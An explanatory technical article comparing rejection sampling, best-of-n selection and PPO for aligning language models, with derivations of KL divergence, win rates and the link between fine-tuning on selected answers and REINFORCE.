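# Rejection sampling compared with PPO and hybrid pipelines for aligning language models

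## What are rejection sampling, PPO and the pipelines that combine them?

Rejection sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are two methods for improving a language model's answers according to a learned measure of quality. Rejection sampling draws several answers to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the best. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Both belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of techniques behind ChatGPT and many later assistants. Developers often use both in the same training run.

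A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

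Training starts from a pretrained model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a model that continues the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this. People, or now often a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers given the tokens before it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually covers only the answer.

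Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe two limits of this kind of imitation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The loss does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from the choice of one synonym over another. It also pushes the policy towards every demonstration in the data, including the poor ones. To address this, they asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better and trained on those judgements.

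A *reward model* turns such judgements into a training signal by reading a prompt and an answer and returning a single score. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each reward-model prompt, which yields six pairs of answers for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine.

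The link between scores and pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 0.4, about 60% of judgements should favour the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 2, about 88% should. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. With a gap of 0.4, the loss for a pair is 0.51 if the chosen answer scores higher and 0.91 if the rejected answer does.

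The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. (The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.) A reward model only approximates the labelers' preferences, and those preferences are themselves noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. For mathematics and code, the reward model can often be replaced by a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the answer is correct and returns a score, usually 0 or 1.

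### High reward, limited drift

Since the reward model is only a proxy, pushing its score as high as possible is a bad idea. Past some point the score goes on rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is known as *overoptimisation*. The usual objective therefore pays for reward and charges for distance from a *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before the optimisation, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

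$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different; with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are most reliable.

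PPO includes the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, in the reward. Choosing the best of n answers involves no $\beta$. The candidates come from the unchanged model, so n determines how far the chosen answers can drift from that model's distribution, and this drift grows at most with the logarithm of n.

### One PPO step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later carried it over to language models. In its usual form there, it keeps four models running:

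- the policy, which training changes;
- the reference policy, which stays frozen;
- the reward model, also frozen;
- the *value model*, which predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in an answer, and which training changes along with the policy.

A step begins by sampling a response from the policy. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, and the policy responds that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The reward model scores the finished sentence 0.7. It doesn't score partial sentences, so the last token receives the whole 0.7.

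The software then applies the *KL penalty*. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's, multiplies it by $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the reward. If the logarithms add up to 2 nats over the sentence and $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.1 and the answer's reward falls to 0.6. Most of the PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of ways to learn from preference data, use this value of $\beta$.

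Whether 0.6 is good depends on how the policy normally does on this prompt, and here the value model comes in. The *advantage* of a token is the reward that actually followed, minus the reward the value model predicted just before that token:

$$A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t}),$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of rewards and penalties from token $t$ to the end. If the value model predicts 0.45 before the first word, the first token has an advantage of 0.15. Suppose that halfway through, once the sentence has mentioned scattering, half of the penalty already lies behind. The remaining return is 0.65, and if the prediction has meanwhile risen to 0.60, the next token's advantage is only 0.05. The early tokens, which turned an average start into a promising answer, get most of the credit. Most implementations replace this plain difference with generalized advantage estimation, which blends short-range and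 long-range estimates to cut the noise.

The last part is the clipped update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

with $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards making it more probable up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to suppress it ends at 0.08. Should the probability have moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the correction goes through in full. Schulman and colleagues tested what the clip is worth on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the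 best result 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the average was 0.82. Without any clip or penalty it was −0.39, because one task went very badly wrong.

PPO also updates the value model to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the actual returns. The policy then samples new answers and the cycle repeats. PPO therefore trains on *on-policy data*, meaning answers from the current model or one very close to it.

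The clip limits how far one round of updates can move the policy from the one that produced the batch, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference policy over the whole run. The clip often has no effect in language-model training because, as Lambert notes, many runs take a single gradient step per batch, so every $\rho_t$ is exactly 1. The penalty is also becoming less common, since many recipes that train against a verifier switch it off.

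### Two uses of rejection sampling

The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling draws from a complicated distribution by drawing from a simpler one and discarding the draws that fail a test. For language models, the simpler distribution is the current model and the test is the reward model. The statistical method accepts draws with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly. The language-model version only loosely resembles this, because it keeps the top-scoring answer even if all the candidates are bad.

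*Best-of-n sampling* happens when the model is in use. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. No weights change, so the policy must generate n answers for every prompt.

*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* uses the same procedure during training. Developers draw and score answers to a large set of prompts, then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones with ordinary supervised learning. Afterwards the model generates only one answer per prompt. Lambert reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. They use a sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 because selection only helps if the answers differ. With a verifier, developers can keep every correct answer instead of only the highest-scoring one.

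They can also pool all the prompts and keep the highest scores overall. In *Lecture 2*, part of a course based on the book, Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers each. Keeping the top answer per prompt gives five examples, while keeping the top five overall includes two answers from one prompt and none from another. Lambert warns that selecting overall can favour easy prompts. The Bradley-Terry formula is another reason for caution, because it compares answers only within a prompt and so does not put the scores of different prompts on a common scale.

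In Lambert's example, the four answers to the first prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose these are answers to the question about the sky, and PPO is at its first update, when the policy still equals the reference policy and the penalty is zero. PPO needs only one answer per prompt, but it can use all four. The value model's prediction before the first token is again 0.45, and the last column gives the first token's advantage.

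| Answer | Score | Best-of-n sampling | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | goes to the user | becomes a training example | more probable (+0.25) |
| B | 0.3 | dropped | dropped | less probable (−0.15) |
| C | 0.5 | dropped | dropped | slightly more probable (+0.05) |
| D | 0.2 | dropped | dropped | less probable (−0.25) |

Both forms of rejection sampling use the scores only to find the highest-scoring answer, so the outcome would be the same if A had scored 0.51 or 5.1. PPO uses the size of each score and learns from bad answers as well as good ones. This gives PPO more information per answer, but also makes it depend on the scale of the reward model's scores and on a second learned model, the value model, whose predictions may be wrong.

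Papers use these names inconsistently. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, uses "rejection sampling" to mean choosing among answers at the time of use. Lambert defines the term as a training method, yet lists WebGPT among its users, next to Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which did train on the chosen answers. Papers also write n, N or K for the number of samples, but in the InstructGPT paper K is the number of answers that a labeler ranks. From here on, n is the number of answers per prompt, and choosing an answer at the time of use and training on chosen answers keep the separate names given above.

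A *hybrid pipeline* is a training recipe that combines rejection sampling with PPO or another optimisation method, for example by fine-tuning on selected answers and then starting PPO from the result. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1's developers trained their reasoning model using reinforcement learning with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares answers within a group and needs no value model. They then used rejection sampling on the resulting model to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

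## How far does choosing the best of n answers move a model?

Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of answers that users see without changing the model's weights. High-scoring answers appear more often than they would from a single draw, and low-scoring ones less often. If no two answers share a score, the size of this shift depends only on n.

### The distribution of the chosen answer

Fix a prompt $x$ and let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh answer from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$. An answer with $F = 0.9$ beats 90% of what the policy writes for that prompt. Best-of-n returns $y$ if one of the n draws is $y$ and the other $n-1$ all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one that produced $y$, so

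$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Choosing the best of $n$ answers multiplies the probability of each answer by $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. With $n = 4$, the median answer becomes half as likely as before and an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely. No answer can become more than four times as likely, because $F$ never exceeds 1.

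The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers. Under the reference policy $F$ takes every value between 0 and 1 with equal density, so the average reduces to an integral over $u = F$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u \,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals $-1/n$.

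The win rate is the probability that the chosen answer outscores a single fresh answer from the reference policy. For an answer at quantile $u$ that probability is $u$ itself, which gives

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive best-of-n's win rate against a single answer without calculus. If we draw $n+1$ answers from the model and give $n$ to best-of-n and the last to its opponent, each is equally likely to be the highest-scoring. The opponent therefore has the highest-scoring answer with probability $1/(n+1)$, and best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

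### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

For years, papers treated the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as always exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the conditions for it to be exact. Every answer must have a different score, and the scores under the reference policy must have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Language models write discrete text, so for real models the formula is only an upper bound.

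Beirami and colleagues show that the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ can greatly overstate the KL divergence. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and they are equally likely. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability $1/2^n$. Selection can at most make the good answer certain, which doubles its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula already gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. The win rate against the original model is also lower than $n/(n+1)$. It approaches 75%, because the original model also gives the good answer half the time, and each of those ties counts as half a win.

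The formula's error is usually small for long answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, and if no answer is much likelier than that, the error is negligible for any practical n. But when they sampled from Google's Gemma 9B with short factual questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well off at around n = 20. They propose an estimate based on the reference policy's probability for the chosen answer, which tracked the true divergence closely in their tests.

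Verifiers create ties because they give every correct answer a score of 1. Suppose the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time and best-of-n picks at random among the correct answers. Selection can make a correct answer at most four times as likely, so the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. At n = 16 it is 1.32 nats, while the standard formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives 1.84.

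Where the formula is inexact, it overstates how far the model moves. Published plots of reward or win rate against KL that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

### Diminishing returns

The table shows the formulas' results for four values of n. The third column gives the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves from some answers to others. The fifth gives the expected score of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the policy's average, assuming the reward model's scores follow a normal distribution.

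| n | KL (nats) | Probability moved | Win rate | Expected score of the best of n | Ceiling at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 80.0% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 78% | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 92% | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99% | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The first four answers raise the expected score by a full standard deviation. The next twelve add 0.74 standard deviations, and the 936 additional answers from n = 64 to n = 1,000 add only 0.90. The win rate flattens even sooner because it cannot exceed 100%.

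Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of only 0.64 nats from the reference policy, yet it moves almost half of the probability, as the third column shows. A PPO policy with an average drift of 2 nats is about as far from its reference as best-of-19. To drift by 10 nats, best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt. PPO training can move the policy any distance, and the trained model still generates only one answer per prompt.

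The last column comes from a result of Mroueh that applies to every policy, however its developers arrived at it. If the scores under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the gain in average score is at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the drift. A better algorithm cannot raise this ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on how the reference policy's scores are distributed. When those scores are normally distributed, best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the maximum gain. These gains are in the reward model's score, and true quality may not rise with it.

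### The policy that PPO aims for

PPO's objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has an exact solution that one can write down without any training. It is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective and rearrange:

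$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Computing $Z(x)$ would require scoring every possible answer, so developers train towards $\pi^*$ with PPO instead of sampling from it directly, though a real PPO run may stop well short of $\pi^*$.

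Both methods reweight the same reference policy. Best-of-n uses the factor $nF^{n-1}$, which depends only on an answer's rank. The optimum of PPO's objective uses $e^{r/\beta}$, which depends on the size of the score. In the earlier example about the sky, answers A and C scored 0.7 and 0.5, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the PPO factor multiplies the odds of A over C by $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, or about 55.

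Best-of-n and $\pi^*$ differ most at the top of the score range. If scores are again normal and $\beta$ is chosen so that $\pi^*$ has the same KL as best-of-4 (0.64 nats), then at the 90th percentile best-of-4 multiplies an answer's probability by 2.9 and $\pi^*$ by 2.2. At the 99.9th percentile, best-of-4 multiplies it by 4.0 and $\pi^*$ by 17, so $\pi^*$ favors rare, very high scores more strongly. It raises the mean score by 1.13 standard deviations, the most possible at this KL, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4. However, its win rate is slightly lower, at 78.7% compared with 80.0%.

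The best-of-$n$ distribution matches the KL-regularized optimum when $nF^{n-1}$ equals $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which requires the logarithm of $F$ to increase linearly with the score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for continuous rewards. Under this condition, the reward has a hard upper limit, and scores become exponentially rarer below it. Nothing suggests that reward models generally behave this way.

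Other results show that best-of-n comes close to the reweighted optimum under weaker conditions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, assume that a model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They let n grow exponentially with the length of the answer, and prove that the KL divergence between the two, divided by that length, goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

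We can conclude little about n = 16 from these theorems, however. At a drift of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer would require $e^{20}$ candidates, or almost half a billion. Mroueh has a bound for finite n that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward divided by the strength of the penalty, so it is informative only when the penalty is strong. Yang and colleagues found more encouraging numerical evidence using random reference policies and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible answers, the divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and with fewer than ten it stayed below 0.5 nats. The divergence may be larger with learned rewards.

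### The best trade-off between win rate and drift

The case for best-of-n is much stronger if the aim is to win comparisons rather than maximise the average score. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) ask which policy has the highest win rate against the reference at a given KL divergence. They prefer the win rate because they think preference judgements show which answer is better but not by how much.

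Their argument is short. A policy's win rate is the average of $F$ over its answers. Maximising the win rate under a KL limit is therefore PPO's problem with the reward $r$ replaced by its quantile $F$, and the solution has the same exponential form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,c\,F(y)},$$

where a larger constant $c$ means more drift. Best-of-n uses a power of $F$ in place of an exponential, and over the range from 0 to 1 the two curves are nearly the same. Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n is never more than one percentage point below the optimum, and that the gap is widest at n = 2. Their formulas give 66.7% for best-of-2 and 67.6% for the best policy with the same drift. At n = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at n = 16 they differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. (The same paper goes on to train a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution,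 so that it needs only one draw.)

This result assumes that the judge uses the same scores that picked the answer, which is false when a learned reward model picks the answer and humans judge it. Sriraman and Block (2026) drop this assumption in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true preference between two answers sampled from the reference policy, and they compare best-of-n with an arbitrary better policy. The shortfall in win rate has two parts. One grows in proportion to n times the error rate, because a larger n gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it has misjudged. The other shrinks as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include good answers.

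With the best choice of n, this shortfall is within a logarithmic factor of a lower bound for any method that can only sample from the reference policy and query the reward model. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they measured expected true reward rather than win rate. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the better measure when pairwise judgements are the only evidence of quality. That seems fair for chat, but it is less convincing where a bad answer does far more harm than a good one does good, because win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one the same.

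### Why best-of-n is not rejection sampling in the statistical sense

Let $p$ be the target distribution in statistical rejection sampling and $q$ the simpler distribution from which candidates are drawn. The method requires a constant $M$ such that $p(y) \le M q(y)$ for every $y$, and it accepts a draw $y$ with probability $p(y)/(M q(y))$. On average it accepts one draw in $M$, and more draws yield more samples from the same $p$.

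Unlike genuine rejection sampling, best-of-n keeps or discards an answer depending on the other answers in the batch. Its target distribution also changes with n, so drawing more answers still yields one answer, but from a more extreme distribution. Genuine rejection sampling could reproduce this distribution by accepting each answer with probability $F^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher, but that would require knowing $F$. It would also take n draws on average, as many as best-of-n.

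Drawing answers until one reaches a fixed score does fit the statistical definition of rejection sampling. This procedure samples from the reference policy restricted to answers that reach the threshold. If a quarter of all answers pass, it needs four draws on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons, against 80% for best-of-4, but its drift is 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. Lowering the threshold until the drift matches reduces its win rate to 73.5%. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure and conclude that it gives a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same computation, but a lower one for the same drift.

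Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, aim genuine rejection sampling at the reweighted policy $\pi^*$. Their method is called RSO. The ratio of $\pi^*$ to the reference policy is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and its largest value, which serves as $M$, is $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z$. Dividing one by the other cancels the incomputable $Z$ and leaves an acceptance probability of

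$$e^{\,(r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta}.$$

Nobody knows the highest score that any possible answer could get, so RSO estimates it from a batch. For each prompt, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw 64 candidates from the supervised fine-tuned model and score them.
2. Set $r_{\max}$ to the highest score among the candidates still in the pool.
3. Go through the pool. For each candidate, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and accept the candidate if the number is below its acceptance probability.
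4. Remove the accepted candidates from the pool and return to step 2, until there are eight.

The four answers about the sky scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Liu and colleagues used in most runs, their acceptance probabilities on the first pass are 100%, 45%, 67% and 37%. At $\beta = 0.05$ they are 100%, 0.03%, 1.8% and 0.005%, so the algorithm mostly takes the answers in order of score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it takes them exactly in that order, which makes keeping the top eight of 64 a special case of RSO. As $\beta$ grows without limit, it accepts every answer. The samples follow $\pi^*$ exactly only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. With 64, the algorithm cannot return an excellent answer that is not among them.

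RSO uses the accepted answers as training data rather than showing them to users. It pairs them, has a reward model label the better answer in each pair, and trains the policy on the pairs with a loss such as that of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested RSO on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter policy and a larger language model as the judge. The trained policy's summaries beat the reference summaries in 71.9% of comparisons, compared with 69.0% when the pairs came straight from the fine-tuned model without the accept/reject step, and 67.7% for DPO on the original human-labelled pairs. Human raters who saw one summary from each of the three preferred RSO's 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the version without the accept/reject step and 21% for DPO.

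With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the accept/reject step added only 0.4 percentage points on summaries, but 3.5 on dialogue. None of the main comparisons includes PPO, so they do not show whether sampling from an approximation of $\pi^*$ beats training towards it. Soft selection did better than hard selection on summaries. Of the four values of $\beta$ that Liu and colleagues tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the highest win rate, ahead of simply keeping the eight top-scoring answers. The same reward model selected the answers and scored the test, which might have been expected to favour hard selection.

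## In what sense is fine-tuning on selected answers reinforcement learning?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss as fine-tuning on human demonstrations, with no value model, clipping or probability ratios. But the policy generates the answers itself, so the first gradient step after sampling is also a step of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

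### The gradient on correct answers

Suppose a verifier gives each answer a reward $r$ of 0 or 1. The success rate on a prompt is the total probability of its correct answers, $p(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)$. To raise it, we need its gradient $\nabla p$, the change of weights that increases $p$ fastest. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the sum over all possible answers becomes an average over sampled ones:

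$$\nabla p(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

REINFORCE estimates this average from samples. If the policy writes $N$ answers across a batch of prompts and $N_+$ of them are correct, the wrong answers contribute zero and the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{correct } y} \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers maximises their average log-probability, whose gradient is the same sum divided by $N_+$. If 400 of 1,000 answers are correct, the supervised step is 2.5 times as long and points in the same direction, so a smaller learning rate makes the two steps identical. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) and Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) both prove versions of this result. The result assumes that the loss sums over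 each answer's tokens. Averaging over them instead gives short answers extra weight.

### Every correct answer, or one per prompt

The match with REINFORCE requires developers to keep every correct answer. If they keep one correct answer per prompt, chosen at random, the expected gradient for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla p(x)}{p(x)} = \nabla \log p(x).$$

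This is the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive it for a procedure that keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers. Averaging over all of a prompt's correct answers instead of picking one gives the same expectation with less noise.

The table shows the expected number of training examples from each of two prompts, one that the policy solves 90% of the time and one that it solves 10% of the time.

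| What developers keep | Success rate 0.9 | Success rate 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct answer out of 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 9 to 1 |
| One correct answer out of 4, if any | 1.00 | 0.34 | 2.9 to 1 |
| One correct answer out of 16, if any | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.2 to 1 |
| One correct answer, however many draws it takes | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Only the last row follows the logarithm exactly, and it takes ten draws on average for the hard prompt. With a fixed number of draws, the hard prompt sometimes yields no correct answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, express this as a weight of $1-(1-p)^n$ on each prompt, the probability that at least one of n answers is correct. At n = 1 the weight is $p$, which gives REINFORCE again, and as n grows the weight approaches 1.

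The two objectives weight improvements differently. Raising one success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to the average success rate as raising another from 0.9 to 1, but on the logarithmic scale the first improvement counts 6.6 times as much.

Whether the logarithm is the better objective is disputed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for it because ordinary classifiers also maximise the log-probability of the right answer. Its main supporting result is that

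$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. REINFORCE keeps only the first term of this sum. Averaging over the correct answers among n draws keeps the first n terms, so additional draws change the objective as well as reducing the noise.

Davis and Recht are unconvinced, pointing out that the analogy with maximum likelihood is exact only when a prompt has a single correct answer, and that a policy able to solve every prompt would maximise both objectives. Their objection is weaker for a model that can't solve every prompt, because the choice of objective then determines which prompts the model improves on. In their analysis, GRPO approximately maximises a third function of the success rate, the arcsine of its square root.

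### Scores instead of pass or fail

When a reward model picks the best of n answers, the chosen answer follows the distribution $nF^{n-1}\pi$, where $F$ is again the fraction of the policy's answers that score lower. The supervised gradient on chosen answers is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,nF(y)^{n-1}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

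which is a policy gradient with $nF^{n-1}$ in place of the reward. With n = 4, the weight is 0.5 for a median answer, 2.9 at the 90th percentile and only 0.004 at the 10th.

All these weights are positive, but they don't make every answer more probable. Because probabilities sum to 1, the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's own answers is zero, so subtracting a constant from every weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The weights average 1. With n = 4, subtracting 1 gives −0.5 for the median answer and +1.9 for the one at the 90th percentile, and the expected update favours answers above the 63rd percentile over those below it.

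The percentiles are measured against the policy that wrote the answers, so this reward changes from round to round. If a round of best-of-4 training succeeds completely, an answer that was at the 90th percentile falls to the 66th, and its weight in the next round is 1.1. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing the best of $n$ answers from a best-of-$n$ policy is the same as choosing the best of $n^2$ from the original. Three perfect rounds of best-of-4 would therefore produce a best-of-64 policy, though no round draws more than four answers per prompt.

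Keeping only the top answer is one of several ways to turn scores into weights. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithmic objective to scores between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold as a separate pass mark. The answers above each threshold share one unit of credit equally. The four answers about the sky, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, get weights of 0.38, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.05. The best answer still gets more than half of the credit, because no other answer passes the thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7.

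### After the first step

The derivations so far average over answers from the current policy, but after one update the stored answers come from the previous policy. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, note that strict on-policy training would need new data after every step. Policy-gradient methods that reuse a batch correct for the change in policy by weighting each token with the probability ratio $\rho_t$, which PPO then clips. Ordinary fine-tuning omits this correction and gives every token a weight of 1.

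According to Russo, the later supervised steps instead move the policy towards a fixed target, the old policy conditioned on success. Suppose the old policy gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and wrong answers the rest of the time. The target gives A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, preserving their three-to-one ratio. REINFORCE with fresh samples has no such target. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the ratio of A to B keeps growing during training because the policy samples A more often.

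The later steps are still useful, and *expectation-maximisation*, a general method for fitting models with hidden variables, explains why. Here the hidden variable is the answer, or the reasoning that leads to it, and the observation is that the answer was correct. For any distribution $q$ over correct answers,

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\big].$$

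The two sides are equal when $q$ is the policy's own distribution over correct answers. The expectation step sets $q$ to that distribution by sampling answers and discarding the failures. The maximisation step, fine-tuning, then raises the right-hand side while $q$ stays fixed. Because the two sides start out equal, the log success rate must rise at least as much as the bound, however many fine-tuning steps the round takes. This argument covers the average over prompts if each prompt contributes one example and samples are unlimited, but it is only approximate with a few thousand stored answers, which a model can overfit.

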